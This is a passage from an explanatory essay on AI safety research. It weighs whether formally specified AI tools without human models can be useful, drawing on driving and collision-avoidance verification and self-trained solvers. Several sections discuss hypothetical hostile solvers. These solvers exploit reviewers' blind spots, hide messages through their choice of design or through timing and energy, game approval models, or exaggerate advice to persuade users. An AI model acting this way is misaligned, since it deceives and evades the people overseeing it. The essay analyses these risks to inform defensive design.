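Neither Garrabrant nor Shah thought an approach without human models was likely to succeed. Garrabrant noted that an AI which learned to reason without human guidance might do so in alien ways that people could not follow. He still wanted researchers to investigate the approach alongside the alternatives, because its risks differed from theirs and he wasn't satisfied with any of them. Shah would not have put resources into it, but he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

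## The argument that such tools have an upper limit on usefulness

Shah's main objection in 2019 was that AI without a human model would be less useful, however safe it was. He argued that an AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways and people want only a few of them, so the system needs information about which ones. Shah measured this information in bits. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so ten bits reduce about a thousand possible behaviours to one.

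The argument has four steps:

1. Picking out the behaviour people want from all possible behaviour takes many bits.
2. The most useful AI systems will be those that get the most bits about what people want, interpret them correctly, and act sensibly where they are still unsure.
3. A system with that much information understands people well enough to model them, even if nobody gave it a human model on purpose.
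4. A system without a human model must therefore have fewer bits, and it will be less useful.

Shah compared Apple's voice assistant Siri, which he thought probably ran on hand-written rules, with Samantha, the AI in the film *Her*, who understands her user so well that he falls in love with her. He expected the limits to appear in particular domains, so he wasn't claiming that every task would suffer. (He also doubted that developers would accept the loss, which is a separate question.)

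The second step mentions interpretation because an AI can mistake a little information for a complete answer. Shah's example was an impact measure, which penalises an AI for changing its surroundings. From this the AI learns only that people prefer small side effects, other things being equal, which Shah considered relatively few bits of information. He worried that an AI with a penalty strong enough to prevent every catastrophe would never do anything. He was more hopeful about AI that learns from how people have already arranged the world. For instance, an intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have taken care to walk around it.

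Kumar and Garrabrant had already conceded much of this in *Thoughts on Human Models*, where they acknowledged that explicit objectives are fragile because people usually leave out something they care about. This is one reason researchers want AI that accepts vaguer instructions and works out the details itself. It is much easier for a city to ask for "better buses for older people" than to write a page of logic, but Kumar and Garrabrant found it hard to see how anyone could automate turning such a request into logic without modelling people.

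They also raised a problem that would remain even if the specification supplied every bit. Modelling people might be the best way to perform some tasks, because developers want AI to reproduce certain human mental abilities, and those abilities may be hard to separate from human preferences.

### An example with a trillion designs

Some invented numbers make the argument easier to test. Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ possible designs for a building, or about a trillion, and 2¹⁰ of them, or 1,024, are acceptable to the people who will use it. The information needed to guarantee an acceptable design is

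log₂(2⁴⁰ ÷ 2¹⁰) = 30 bits

Now suppose the architects write a formal specification that allows every acceptable design but supplies only 22 bits. It leaves 2¹⁸ designs, or 262,144, of which 1 in 256 is acceptable. The missing eight bits are a specification gap. If the solver picks one of the remaining designs at random, it will almost certainly return an unacceptable one, together with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

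Solvers rarely choose at random. A solver might, for example, look for the cheapest design that meets the specification. Suppose it always returns a design from the cheapest sixteenth of those remaining (16,384 designs), with each equally likely. Its chance of success depends on how many of the 1,024 acceptable designs are in that group.

| Acceptable designs among the cheapest 16,384 | Chance that the result is acceptable | Compared with a random choice |
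|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 in 16 | As good as 4 more bits |
| 64 | 1 in 256 | The same |
| 4 | 1 in 4,096 | As bad as 4 fewer bits |
| 0 | None | No chance of success |

The last two rows are the worrying ones. A very cheap building may be cheap because it lacks something everyone wants but nobody thought to require.

A hostile solver that knew what people wanted would be worse still. Even if the specification supplied 29 bits, so that half of the remaining designs were acceptable, the solver could return an unacceptable one every time. A solver that knew nothing about people couldn't do this deliberately, which is a point in Kumar and Garrabrant's favour.

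### What happens to the things people leave out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses this problem mathematically. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI an objective that includes only some of them. The person wants more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so the AI can improve its score by taking resources away from the omitted attributes. If this process settles down, the omitted attributes end up at their lowest possible levels. The paper proves necessary and sufficient conditions under which continuing to optimise any such objective makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low.

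Suppose a bus company must divide 100 units of money between running its buses (x) and maintaining them (y), and that the value of a plan to the public is x × y. The company starts with x = 20 and y = 80, for a value of 1,600, and asks an AI to increase x. At first this helps, and the value reaches 2,500 when the two amounts are equal. But it falls to 900 when x is 90, and to zero when the company spends nothing on maintenance. (On a logarithmic scale, the value would fall without limit as y approached zero.)

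The result depends on the AI continuing to increase its objective. A formal specification can set minimum levels instead. If it requires x to be at least 50 and y to be at least 40, every plan that spends the whole budget is worth at least 2,400, or 96 percent of the maximum. Nobody has to specify exactly how the public values frequent buses against reliable ones. Rough minimums like these can protect most of the value, as long as someone remembers to set one for maintenance.

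The theorem also requires the attributes to compete for resources, so a solver that speeds up a program without changing its results may not have to sacrifice anything. The paper finds that people can do better if they update the objective over time. This is easy with a tool, because they can read a draft and revise the specification before anyone acts on it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare objectives for AI with contracts between people. Economists have long studied why contracts leave things out. The parties can't foresee everything, and writing a term for every possibility would cost more than it was worth. Contracts still work because law and culture fill many of the gaps. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving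 boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

This supports Shah's argument, because much of the worker's usefulness comes from knowledge that isn't in the contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that fills gaps the way people do, by drawing on shared norms. Such an AI would need a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's broad sense.

But people have already written down some of these norms. Building codes require fire exits and handrails, so architects don't have to think of them for each project, and a formal version of one code could serve thousands of specifications. Economists also point out that a contract can specify who decides when something unexpected happens. With a tool, users keep the right to decide, but they still have to notice that the plan goes through the vase.

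### Information that is easy to write down

Shah's third step does not always hold. A solver can have a lot of information about what people want without understanding people, because mathematics can sometimes express that information very briefly.

The earlier function f, which returns the larger of two numbers, is an extreme case. With 64-bit numbers, there are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, each with a 64-bit result. The one-line specification of f fixes every bit of every result, or 2¹³⁴ bits in total. By Shah's measure, this is a vast amount of information about what the user wants, but the solver learns almost nothing about the user from it.

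A specification can also supply few bits but take a lot of understanding to write. If one building design in a thousand would be catastrophic, a specification that excluded exactly those designs would supply only about 0.0014 bits, because it would rule out so few possibilities. But the architects might need to understand a great deal about buildings and people to write it.

The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to how hard a specification is to write. Shah's argument holds for tasks where no one can express the missing information formally with reasonable effort, and where an AI would have to learn from people what they want.

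For some tasks, the information already exists in a usable form. Engineers who replace an old program can require the new one to give the same results on every valid input, without first listing everything the old one does. This also preserves any mistakes they don't explicitly exclude. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends work on inferring formal specifications from old code and its tests. Similarly, Omohundro's proposed list of approved DNA sequences would contain the judgement of a biosafety board, and a machine could follow the list without information about how the board reached its decisions.

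Ammann also separates safety from performance. Engineers could list the conditions a system must avoid separately from those it should reach, and the first list can be much more cautious than a full account of what people want. This is a good reply to the claim that a safety specification must contain all human values, but it doesn't answer Shah's argument about usefulness. An empty building site might meet every safety requirement for a hospital without being able to treat any patients.

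In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro took almost the opposite view to Shah. He claimed that an AI that accepts only formal problem specifications and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved just as well as an AI with goals of its own. This may be true of problems that people have managed to specify, but he didn't explain in the comment how they would specify the rest. Ammann thought natural language was too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally, so two co-authors of the same framework appear to disagree about how much can be formally specified.

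### Letting people choose among candidates

The architects could also supply the missing eight bits by reviewing designs and rejecting the ones they disliked. They would need to review 256 designs, on average, to find an acceptable one. At half an hour per design, that is 128 hours of work, which may be reasonable for a hospital but not for a garden shed. Each further missing bit would double the work, so 20 missing bits would require about a million reviews.

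The architects would also make mistakes. Suppose they are as accurate as the reviewers in the transit example, who passed 90 percent of good designs and 5 percent of bad ones. That was enough when one design in ten was good. When only one in 256 is good, a design that passes has only a 7 percent chance of being good. To raise that chance to two in three, the architects would have to pass fewer than 0.2 percent of the bad designs. This is the selection problem that Kumar and Garrabrant expected to remain even without a human model.

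Good questions would be much more efficient than reviews. When the architects reject a design, they usually rule out only that one of the 262,144 possibilities. The answer to a question such as whether every floor needs step-free access might rule out half of them. Eight questions whose answers each halved the number of remaining designs, without excluding any acceptable ones, would supply all the missing information. The architects could then add the answers to the specification and run the solver again.

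However, someone has to know which questions to ask. A solver without a human model could list thousands of ways the designs differ, but it couldn't tell that people care more about step-free access than about the colour of the pipes behind the walls. An AI that understood people could suggest much better questions.

### A separate model of human approval

Another possibility is to give information about people to a different component and withhold it from the solver. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes several components that could work this way. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services that each perform a bounded task, with no need for a single agent pursuing goals across all of them.

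In Drexler's proposed system for engineering design, one layer discusses the project with people in ordinary language. A second layer translates their informal ideas into formal technical specifications and helps refine them. The core then generates, simulates and scores candidate designs.

Drexler also suggests building models that predict human approval, which could help people oversee this process. Developers would train the models on news, fiction, law, court records and other material that shows how people react to events. People could improve the models by trying to fool them with difficult cases. Drexler thinks such a model would be better at predicting whether people would care about something than whether they would approve of it. If the model predicted that people would care but it was unclear whether they would approve, the system could ask a person.

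In the building example, suppose an approval model passes 90 percent of acceptable designs and 1 percent of unacceptable ones. If it screens all 262,144 designs, it passes about 922 good ones and 2,611 bad ones. The architects then need to look at only about four designs, on average, to see a good one. If their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, a design that passes both checks has an 86 percent chance of being acceptable.

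The model's mistakes and the architects' would probably be related, because the model learned from human judgements. In the worst case, every bad design that got past the model would also get past the architects. The final design would then have only about a one-in-four chance of being acceptable, and the architects' review would add almost nothing.

How the system uses the approval model also matters. If the solver searches for designs that score well with the model, it will tend to find the model's mistakes, and the system as a whole will have the problem that Kumar and Garrabrant described. If the model only screens finished designs and the solver never receives the results, the system selects for those mistakes much less strongly, but the solver will waste most of its computation on designs that people don't want.

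Drexler also suggests that developers train AI that gives advice to maximise the value of the result *if* people follow its advice, so that it gains nothing by making them more likely to follow it. Suppose one plan is worth 10 and has a 90 percent chance of acceptance, while another is worth 12 and has a 30 percent chance. An adviser that weighs each plan's value by its chance of acceptance prefers the first (9 against 3.6), and it could do better still by exaggerating the second plan's benefits to persuade people to accept it. An adviser that assumes acceptance recommends the second plan. Drexler warns that competition between developers may still favour AI that gives appealing advice over AI that gives good advice.

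The separate component addresses part of Shah's argument, because the whole system can use a human model even though the solver doesn't contain one. A limit on the solver therefore doesn't necessarily limit the system. But someone still has to build a reliable approval model. Drexler thought this might be fairly straightforward for self-driving cars and intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

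Drexler's account of machine translation also supports Shah. Developers never formally specify what it means to translate a sentence. They define the task through training data and performance measures, and the systems learn from a huge amount of human writing. Drexler uses this example to show that an AI can stick to one task without a formal specification. It also shows that a very useful service can depend on information nobody has expressed formally. A formally specified tool could not offer the same service unless someone first worked out how to specify a good translation.

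### Shah's later question about human psychology

Shah returned to the subject after Ammann published her reply to critics. Ammann had written that the framework was meant for AI that might be too dangerous to interact with directly, partly because it could model and exploit human psychology. In *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, Shah wrote that he generally liked formal verification and had spent part of his PhD on program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs), but he strongly expected the framework not to handle such AI.

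He asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Engineers could allow for a wider range of heat loss with the heater, but it is much less clear how they would bound what a clever argument might persuade someone to do.

Ammann's post offered one way to avoid the question. If the solver must also prove that its solution is the only one that meets the specification, it can only return that solution or decline to answer. This choice carries at most one bit, so the solver has almost no room to hide a message. Another reader, replying to Shah, proposed assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than N bits and limiting how often they may use the AI. The reader admitted that nobody knows a good value for N, and added that an AI might also leak information through the time or energy it takes to answer.

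Requiring a unique solution would make specifications harder to meet but not necessarily harder to write. In the building example, singling out one design takes 40 bits, ten more than guaranteeing an acceptable one. The extra ten bits don't have to describe what people want, because once every remaining design is acceptable, the architects can number the designs and ask for the first. They could do the same with the 22-bit specification, which would stop the solver from sending a message through its choice but would not make the first design any more likely to be acceptable.

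The restriction would also prevent the architects from asking the solver for a range of candidates. A free choice among 262,144 designs can carry 18 bits, so 256 candidates could carry about 4,600 bits from a solver the architects didn't trust. If they wanted to review that many designs, they would have to choose the candidates themselves, perhaps by drawing random numbers.

Shah recognised that developers could restrict such AI to tasks with verified, unique solutions, but asked what fraction of economically valuable work those tasks would cover. Nobody in the discussion gave an estimate. Ammann's post had argued that even if each application was narrow, people could use the same process to build many of them, including verified software and hardware and controls for power grids, water supplies and transport. That is a reason to think the total could be large, but it doesn't establish the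 size.

### Which kind of limit remains

The argument is convincing as a claim about particular domains. People can't list in advance everything that makes a translation good or a piece of advice wise, and the systems that translate or advise well have learned from people. The limit may move, because people can sometimes specify part of an open-ended task precisely. For example, an architect can specify how much weight a hospital's floors must hold, even without being able to specify what would make the building beautiful.

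The argument doesn't establish a low limit on total value. Even if formal tools are useless for conversation and advice, they might secure most critical software or design much better chips. Their total value depends on which tasks people can specify and what solving those tasks would make possible, and Shah's four steps don't cover either question.

For many tasks between these extremes, the limit is the human labour needed to write the specification. People can usually make a specification more complete by thinking of more cases, answering more questions and reviewing more designs, but they will do so only if the result is worth the effort. If a specification takes 1,000 hours to write and saves one hour each time someone uses the result, it saves time overall only after 1,000 uses. A widely used payment-processing program would reach that number almost immediately, but a plan for one family's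 holiday never would. An AI with a good model of humans could reduce the 1,000 hours by asking questions and drafting the specification.

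## Formal specifications that have to include assumptions about people

Engineers already write formal specifications for machines that share roads and cockpits with people. These machines are a good test of Shah's claim that useful AI has to model people, because they would be dangerous if their designers ignored how drivers and pilots behave.

### The distance between two cars

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted a proof of safety because testing would take too long. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours, so an automated car would have to drive some 30 million miles to show that it was as safe, and 30 billion to show that it was a thousand times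 safer. Engineers would have to repeat the testing whenever they changed the planning software.

No proof can show that a car will never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by other vehicles cannot avoid one that swerves into it. RSS is therefore designed to ensure that the car never causes an accident, provided that other road users behave within reasonable limits.

The simplest rule covers one car following another in a single lane. The rear car must leave a gap of at least

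d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car may take up to t seconds to respond, and in that time it may accelerate by up to a. It then brakes at b_min or harder. The rule assumes that the front car never brakes harder than b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

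Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with t = 1 s, a = 3 m/s² and b_min = 4 m/s². The table also shows how many cars could use the lane per hour if each were five metres long and kept exactly the required gap.

| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 93 m | 1,110 |
| 8 m/s² | 111 m | 930 |
| No limit | 168 m | 630 |

The rear car can't know how hard the car ahead can brake, so b_max, the maximum braking the rule allows for, is an assumption about other road users. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors acknowledge that a high value makes the rule safer but driving more defensive. With no limit on b_max, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They want regulators to choose the values.

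Hasuo (2022) writes in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that the parameter values depend on traffic laws, regional customs and vehicle specifications. Hasuo also points to work on IEEE 2846, an industry standard for the assumptions in safety models of automated driving. Researchers can measure from recordings of traffic how often drivers brake harder than a given limit, but someone still has to decide how often is acceptable.

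The guarantee no longer holds if the driver ahead brakes harder than the assumed limit. Suppose the rear car leaves 93 metres because it assumes a limit of 6 m/s², but the driver ahead brakes at 8 m/s². In the worst case the rule allows, the rear car speeds up for a second, then brakes at 4 m/s² and hits the stationary car at about 12 m/s (44 km/h). If it had held its speed during that second, it would have stopped about six metres short. It could also have sped up and still avoided the crash by braking at 4.7 m/s².

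*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof that a rule for following another car prevents collisions. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion.

Other RSS rules are harder to turn into numbers, such as the rule against cutting in recklessly and the rule that right of way is "given, not taken". *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) calls the line between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally social", because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Engineers can set a minimum gap for changing lanes, but no proof can show that the gap matches what people mean by "recklessly".

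### A pilot's response to a warning

Large airliners carry a collision warning system called TCAS. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS tells the pilot to climb or descend, or not to do one of these. It can't fly the plane, so safety depends on how the pilot responds. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X as its successor.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that the collision avoidance system TCAS is designed on the assumption that a pilot will respond after five seconds and then accelerate at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. Radar recordings show that pilots don't always do this. In 2002, TCAS instructed one aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, to climb and another to descend. The pilot of the first followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead, and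 the two aircraft collided. TCAS could have prevented the collision by detecting that the first aircraft was descending and instructing the second to climb, but its rules didn't allow that reversal.

ACAS X's designers replaced the single prediction with probabilities. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, describes an early design in which a pilot who receives a first warning has a one-in-six chance of responding in each second. The average delay is still five seconds, but about a third of delays are longer. The more detailed of the paper's two models has 49 states, each combining what the system has advised with what the pilot is doing. The system can't observe the pilot, so it uses Bayes' rule to estimate from the aircraft's vertical speed whether the pilot is complying. A program calculates in advance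 which advice has the lowest expected cost in each situation and stores the results in a table.

Whether a specification treats a pilot's response time as a prediction or as an upper limit can change what the system should do. In a simplified version of ACAS X in which pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond, the best policy is to give no warning in the last five seconds before a possible collision, because the warning would come too late. A real pilot might respond sooner and avoid the crash. A designer who treated five seconds as the longest possible delay would have no reason to keep the system silent.

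In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) verified ACAS X's advice by assuming limits on how pilots respond. In their model, the pilot starts to comply within a maximum delay and then accelerates at or above a minimum rate until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. ACAS X's specification sets the delay and rate at five seconds and g/4 for most advice, and at three seconds and g/3 for stronger follow-up instructions. Before complying, the pilot may accelerate up or down within a separate limit.

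These limits can make a large difference. Suppose an aircraft is flying level and the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or faster. The table shows how long the aircraft takes to gain 100 feet if the pilot does only the minimum.

| What the pilot does first | Time to gain 100 feet |
|---|---|
| Responds at once | 5.6 seconds |
| Flies level for five seconds | 10.6 seconds |
| Accelerates downwards at g/6 for five seconds | 18.4 seconds |

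For each piece of advice, the researchers worked out where another aircraft could be without coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the pilot's own, whatever the pilot did within the limits. They proved the results in KeYmaera X and then compared them with the advice in ACAS X's table for 648 billion situations. The comparison took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores.

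An early version of the analysis required each piece of advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. ACAS X's designers considered this too strict, because the system starts with mild advice to avoid bothering pilots and strengthens it if necessary. Jeannin and colleagues therefore wrote a second condition that also accepted advice if a later instruction could make it safe.

Even then, they found between 32 million and 899 million situations, at most 0.14 percent of the total, in which the table's advice did not meet the condition but other advice would have. The number depended heavily on the assumptions about pilots. For one pair of delays, it rose from 39 million to 669 million as the researchers raised the limits on how hard the pilot might accelerate.

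The condition was cautious and rejected some safe advice, so not every failure was dangerous. In at least 11 billion situations, no available advice met the condition. The comparison did not cover the values that ACAS X calculates between table entries, and it assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions.

The model also assumed that the other aircraft flew in a straight line. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) replaced this assumption with a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre in the worst possible way. It proved that, under stated conditions, the first pilot can always avoid a near-collision. The proof still had to limit the other aircraft's acceleration, because nobody can guarantee an escape from a more agile aircraft. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) lists the first pilot's reaction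 time as another assumption of the earlier proofs.

### Bounds and learned models

Kumar and Garrabrant's definition of a human model includes any model of how people behave, so a limit on how hard drivers brake counts as one. Both cases therefore support Shah's claim in a literal sense. But the limit is very different from what a language model learns from human writing. Engineers wrote the limit, anyone can read and challenge it, and it describes what drivers do without representing what they want or believe.

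Most of the dangers that Kumar and Garrabrant described don't apply to a number such as a maximum braking rate. A solver can't use it to find out which flaws its reviewers will miss or which argument would persuade them, and the number can't suffer. If a programmer reversed a sign in the RSS formula, the car might follow much too closely, but it would not be optimizing for whatever people hate most.

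The main danger is that the assumed number is wrong, and a capable solver can make this worse. A solver that maximizes the number of cars on a road will use exactly the minimum gap, leaving no margin for an error in b_max. A hostile solver could design a warning system that works whenever the pilot responds within five seconds but fails disastrously if the pilot takes 5.1. Engineers can reduce this risk by adding weaker requirements outside the normal limits. For example, they could require the aircraft to stay 500 feet apart if the pilot takes up to five seconds, and at least not to collide if the pilot takes up to eight.

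An assumed limit on people's behaviour can stop holding because people react to the machine. Other drivers might start cutting into the gaps that automated cars leave, and pilots might ignore a system that warns them too often. A limit based on tyre grip is less likely to fail this way than one based on drivers' habits.

Learned models of behaviour have this problem too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a traffic simulator could predict accidents accurately for one driving program and fail for the next. If the new program occasionally did something strange that confused human drivers, a simulator built from ordinary traffic might not include their reactions. The paper concludes that showing that such a simulator is realistic would be at least as hard as validating the driving program.

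The pilot model in ACAS X's early design falls between a bound and a learned model. It estimates something about the pilot that the system can't see, but it has only 49 states, few enough for an engineer to draw on a few sheets of paper. Londner and Moss warn in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* that the usual pilot models ignore the details of each encounter, so simulations that use them may underestimate the risk of collision. A more detailed model could correct this, but it would be harder to inspect. Engineers could instead keep the detailed model out of the solver and use it only to test a finished design.

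### Human preferences inside a task

A specification can contain information about what people want even if it never mentions them. In Hasuo's account of RSS, b_min is the hardest braking that is still comfortable, so the figure of 4 m/s² represents passengers' preferences, although a solver processes it only as a number in a formula.

ACAS X's early design has a similar number, a penalty of 0.01 for a first warning, compared with 1 for a near-collision. If we ignore the smaller penalties for changing the advice later, the system should therefore warn the pilot only if doing so reduces the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. The warning penalty stands for many facts about people, such as how much a false alarm distracts pilots and how soon they stop trusting a system that gives too many.

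The designers worked out some of these facts through six rounds of running simulations, asking experts to judge the results and adjusting the system, rather than by formal derivation. In the simulations that Kochenderfer and colleagues report, ACAS X had 47 percent less collision risk than TCAS and gave 40 percent fewer warnings. This is good evidence that a system can be very useful without a learned model of human wishes. But ACAS X outperformed TCAS partly because people who understood pilots had spent a lot of time choosing its numbers.

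Numbers like these also reveal a little about the people who chose them. A solver could learn almost nothing from one braking limit, but from thousands of specifications for stairs, chairs, alarms and medicines it might infer how large people are, what they can hear and which drugs poison them. That could matter if the solver were hostile, although it would still be far from knowing how to deceive a particular reviewer. People could hide some of this information, for example by asking for a floor that supports a given load without saying what will stand on it.

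### Tasks that bounds cannot cover

*No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023) uses ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, as a typical example of a task with a mathematical specification. Engineers can check a trained system against that specification. Without one, they can still try to prove that small changes in the input don't change the output. For a system that gives medical advice, such a proof might show that a spelling mistake won't alter its recommendation, but a system that always gave the same bad advice would also pass.

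**City transit.** To guarantee short waits in the invented city, a specification could require

wait(x, p) ≤ 10 minutes, for every p in P(x)

Here x is a design for the network, and P(x) contains every pattern of travel that might follow if the city built it. The set depends on the design because a new line changes where people live, work and shop. If the engineers know only that a line will carry between 20,000 and 80,000 passengers a day, they must buy enough trains for 80,000, most of which might run empty. To narrow the range, they need a model of how people choose their journeys. They also have to judge how much farther a few disabled passengers should have to walk so that everyone else can wait less. Some requirements, such as keeping trains apart or putting a stop within 500 metres of every home, need neither the model nor this judgement.

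**Clinical advice.** Suppose a medicine works at doses of 10 milligrams or more and is harmful above 15. If the patient takes exactly the prescribed dose, D, anything from 10 to 15 is fine. Now suppose the specification allows for a patient who takes anywhere from half the dose to double. It must require both

D/2 ≥ 10 and 2D ≤ 15

so D would have to be at least 20 and at most 7.5. No dose qualifies, and the solver can only report that the task is impossible. A doctor who knew the patient might see that this one always follows instructions. Alternatively, a nurse could give each dose, which would narrow the range without anyone having to predict the patient's behaviour. But the choice between a longer life and fewer side effects depends on what this patient values, and no limit on behaviour can supply that.

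Suppose a buyer is negotiating for a machine worth £110,000 to them and can make only one offer. The seller's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anywhere from £60,000 to £100,000. A buyer who wants a guaranteed deal must offer £100,000 and gains £10,000. A buyer who uses the probabilities does best by offering £85,000, which the seller accepts 62.5 percent of the time, for an average gain of about £15,600. A buyer who knew the seller's exact limit would gain £30,000 on average. Most of the value here comes from knowing what another person will accept. A formally specified tool could check that a contract was consistent or stayed within a budget, but it would be a weak negotiator.

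A specification might try to forbid a tool from manipulating its users. Let c(m) be what a user chooses after reading message m, and let c* be what the same user would choose with full information and plenty of time to think. The specification could require c(m) = c* for every message the tool may send. This would forbid some honest answers, because a person can read a truthful message and still choose badly. Worse, nobody can calculate c(m) or c* without a detailed model of the user, and a solver with access to that model could look for messages that exploit the model's errors. Letting the tool return only a design and a proof, as in an audit, is easier because nobody then has to define manipulation.

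### Complexity as a reason to leave people out

Even if someone could describe human behaviour formally, engineers would have good reason to keep it out of the main specification. A specification with ten requirements has 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and one with a hundred has 4,950. Each pair may need its own code and its own part of the proof, and people have to read the whole specification to find mistakes. Human behaviour is especially hard to specify because, like an old program without documentation, it did not develop in a way that makes it easy to describe.

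Programmers have a similar problem with languages such as C. If they prove only that a C program is correct, anyone relying on the proof has to trust a long formal definition of C. If they also verify the compiler, they can prove a single theorem about what the machine code does. The definition of C is then only a step inside the proof, and a mistake in it either makes the proof fail or has no effect on the final theorem. In principle, an AI could use detailed models of people in the same way, to help find a solution, while the theorem that people rely on was only about the result.

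This works if the description of the result doesn't have to include people. ACAS X's goal, for example, consists of two distances between aircraft. The pilot appears only in the assumptions, and wouldn't be needed there if an autopilot carried out the advice, because engineers could measure the autopilot's delay instead. A good result of medical advice can't be described this way, because it depends partly on what the patient thinks of it. An AI that used models of people in this way would still carry the dangers that worried Kumar and Garrabrant.

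## Whether a capable solver can be built without learning from people

A solver trained on human writing has learned about people even if its specification never mentions them. To avoid this, developers would have to build a capable solver from other material. They have been trying since at least 2017.

Material can come from people without being about them. If a programmer types in the rule that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, the solver learns about triangles and practically nothing about the programmer. A diary, by contrast, is about its author. The distinction isn't sharp, because *Thoughts on Human Models* points out that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer. Still, according to the post, an AI is much less likely to model people if it trains in a virtual world generated by a program than if it trains on human text and video.

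### Solvers trained on little or no human writing

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It was given the rules but no human games. In a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. The rules of a board game supply everything this kind of training needs, including a starting position and a way to tell who won.

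Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a system mathematics in a similar way in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*. Their system, Minimo, started with a randomly initialised neural network and the axioms of one field (logic, arithmetic or group theory). It generated statements, tried to prove them and trained on the results, aiming for statements it could only just prove. At first it proved only 10 to 20 percent of them, but it also learned from its failures. For example, an attempt to prove 2 + 1 = 0 might produce a proof of 2 + 1 = 3, which the system then trained on as if that had been the goal.

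Over five rounds of training, Minimo got steadily better at proving theorems from two small sets it hadn't trained on, 35 from a logic textbook and 10 from a teaching game about whole numbers. It couldn't add its theorems to a library and build on them, so it usually made its statements harder by making them longer. In the last round, the statement about groups that needed the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Both sides equal e, because combining e with any element of a group leaves that element unchanged, just as multiplying a number by 1 does.

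Mathematicians dismiss some statements as not worth proving, but it is hard to tell a program why. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) explains that rewarding a system for every new state it reaches works well for learning to solve a maze, but not for mathematics, where only some new states are interesting. A formally specified tool can leave the choice of theorem to its users. During training, though, it may need some sense of which definitions and intermediate results are worth keeping, and the obvious way to get that is to learn from mathematicians.

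Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) avoided this difficulty by working in a narrow field. A program drew random diagrams, and a deduction engine with a fixed set of rules worked out every fact it could about each one. The program then traced each fact back to the points and steps that proved it. A language model trained on 100 million of these synthetic examples learned to suggest points to add to a diagram, which is often the hard part of a geometry proof. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

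Later work made this weaker evidence about learning. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that came within four problems of AlphaGeometry without a neural network, with the help of an algebraic method from the 1970s. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved 25 problems by adding extra points at random, and 28 with simple rules for choosing promising points, such as places where three lines meet. The paper also reports that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong. Olympiad geometry therefore needs little learning of any kind when a fast deduction engine is available, so success there is less informative about fields that have no such engine.

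AlphaGeometry 2 is the closest thing to a controlled experiment. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that it solved 42 of 50 olympiad problems, compared with 27 for the original system and 16 for the new deduction engine alone. The system combines several language models built on Google's Gemini architecture. Some trained from scratch on synthetic theorems, while others first trained on public mathematics datasets. The researchers compared one model of each kind, both with 3.3 billion parameters. The pretrained model started ahead, but the two were level after 200 billion tokens (word fragments) of geometry and did equally well on the olympiad problems.

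The human mathematics did help the full system, which solved more problems by combining the slightly different points that the two kinds of model suggested. But for a single model with enough synthetic examples, earlier training on human mathematics made no measurable difference. The experiment can't show what would happen in a field where nobody can generate 300 million solved examples.

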